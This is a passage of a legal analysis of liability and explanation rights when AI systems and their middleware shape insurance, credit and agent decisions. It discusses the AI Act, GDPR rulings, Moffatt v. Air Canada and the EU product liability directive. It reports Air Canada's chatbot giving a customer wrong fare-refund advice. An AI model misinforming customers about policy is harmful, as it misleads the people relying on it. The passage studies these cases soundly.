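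The right to an explanation under Article 86 seems more promising. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if an official took part, so a claims handler's signature wouldn't remove it. It is less clear whether anyone can use it yet. The Omnibus postponed parts of the Act, but not Article 86, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a fund that received a request now could reply that it doesn't yet have a high-risk system.

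Responsibility along the supply chain depends on who assembled the system. A fund that combines a model, a sampler and a repair package, and puts the result into service under its own name, is likely to be the provider as well as the deployer. Article 25 creates a duty that helps the fund get information from its suppliers, and the Omnibus added fines for suppliers and providers that ignore it. The duty doesn't cover publicly available free and open-source tools, except for general-purpose models. Several of the repair packages described earlier are open source, so their developers don't have to explain to the fund how a missing decision becomes "approve", though the fund can read the code.

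The Omnibus also lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain data and documents. According to Cuatrecasas, that supervision mainly covers systems from companies that also developed the underlying model, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Such an order can preserve an existing log but can't recover an answer that nobody stored.

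### When a score or a default is the decision

The GDPR already applies to the private insurer. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

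When two companies share the work, it is harder to settle what counts as a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2023 on *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from the agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the decisions. Those customers generally didn't have the details behind the scores, so only SCHUFA could have explained the refusal.

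The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap by treating the score as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court took this fact from the German court's description, so the same score might not count as a decision if a lender gave it little weight.

Middleware could produce a similar gap. Suppose an outside repair service fills in "deny" whenever the model leaves out the decision, and the insurer almost always acts on the result. By the Court's reasoning, the service's output could count as the decision. However, SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, whereas a repair service usually processes data on its customer's instructions, so the main duties under the GDPR would usually stay with the insurer.

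The ruling probably has more effect on the claims handler's role. A handler who approves nearly every "deny" on the screen plays much the same part as a bank that refuses nearly every applicant with a low score. The insurer would struggle to argue that a person made the decision and so Article 22 doesn't apply. Human intervention after a complaint has the same weakness if the reviewer sees only "deny" and the reason the model wrote after it.

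A later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), concerns what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand either.

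Under this standard, the insurer can't simply write that its AI weighed the evidence and found against the claim. The permitted values are part of the procedure the insurer actually applied, and it could describe them in one sentence without a formula.

The Austrian dispute also involved something close to a silent change. According to the Austrian court, Dun & Bradstreet had given the customer a score that indicated very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The judges in Luxembourg held that the customer has a right to an explanation of any such difference. An insurance customer who saw "probably covered" on one page and "denied" on another would have good grounds to demand the same.

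But the insurer might satisfy the ruling without mentioning the list. The judges suggested that a company could explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. A letter saying that Dr Adler's report could lead to approval would fit that suggestion and be more useful to most customers than an account of the schema. The customer still wouldn't learn that the software had no way to return an incomplete claim. Trade secrecy is a weaker excuse for leaving this out, because a company that relies on it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

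The GDPR also gives people access to the personal data that a company holds about them. A stored answer that a named customer's claim has "insufficient evidence" would very likely count as personal data, so the customer could obtain the second row of the log entry through an ordinary request. Customers have good reason to want this record, but the possibility of such requests also gives a cautious insurer a reason not to keep it.

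### Paying without finding the cause

A company can lose a case even if nobody establishes how its software produced the disputed text. Air Canada lost such a case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel.

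Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

Air Canada had given the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The wrong advice could have come from a language model, an old script or a filter that deleted a condition, and the result would have been the same. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. This approach helps a customer who wants a refund and can't investigate the software. It helps later customers less, because a ruling that doesn't identify the fault can't require the company to correct it.

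Air Canada was in the best position to prove what the reduced fare would have been, but it offered no figure, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's. A company that discards its model's original outputs could be at a similar disadvantage in a dispute over what the model wrote, although a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts.

The European Union's new product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The recitals, printed in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), extend these rules to AI systems and to software that people use over a network.

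These rules cover death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. They don't cover the loss of money alone, so they do little for the insurer's customer, who was wrongly denied a payment. The insurer couldn't claim for its deleted archive either, because only natural persons can claim and the files were professional. The exclusion of financial loss also affects financial agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses of its AI agent with the customer, and notes that the Directive doesn't cover lost money.

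A separate AI Liability Directive would have made evidence easier to obtain in fault-based claims, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were split on the idea in October.

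The Directive does cover a truncated command that destroys private data. Suppose an agent on a home computer issues such a command, a repair function completes it, and the shell deletes family photographs that have no backup. The company that sold the agent under its own brand is liable for the defect. A business that supplied the repair function as a component can also be liable, and the family can demand full compensation from either. If volunteers wrote the function and gave it away outside any business, only the company that built it into the agent has to pay.

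A component's maker isn't liable if the fault lies in the design of the whole product or in the instructions the manufacturer gave it. The supplier of a sampler that faithfully enforces somebody else's list could use this defence. The companies may therefore have to establish in detail, between themselves, what each program did, but the family doesn't need to.

Once the family has made its claim plausible, a court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and may require it in a form that is easy to understand. According to the recitals, the company may have to compile new documents from the information it holds. If it fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product lacks a logging function that the law requires, but the AI Act's logging duty won't apply to an ordinary home agent, so there may be no log to disclose.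 The family can still rely on a presumption for technically complex products if proof would be excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

National law will affect how much this helps, since a directive binds private companies only through the laws that each country passes. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who write for the companies' side, reported in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing theirs. Finland and Sweden proposed to drop the word "excessive" from the test, which could make the presumption easier to obtain there. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, five days before the new rules were due to start.

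People have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Even where the AI Act requires logs, the minimum retention period is six months, so a company that deletes its records as soon as it is allowed to may have none left when the claim arrives.

A company that still has its logs can decide whether keeping them secret is worth the consequences. If it refuses to disclose them, the court presumes a defect, and the company will probably have to compensate the family. The family may then never learn that a program added a quotation mark and a brace to an unfinished command.
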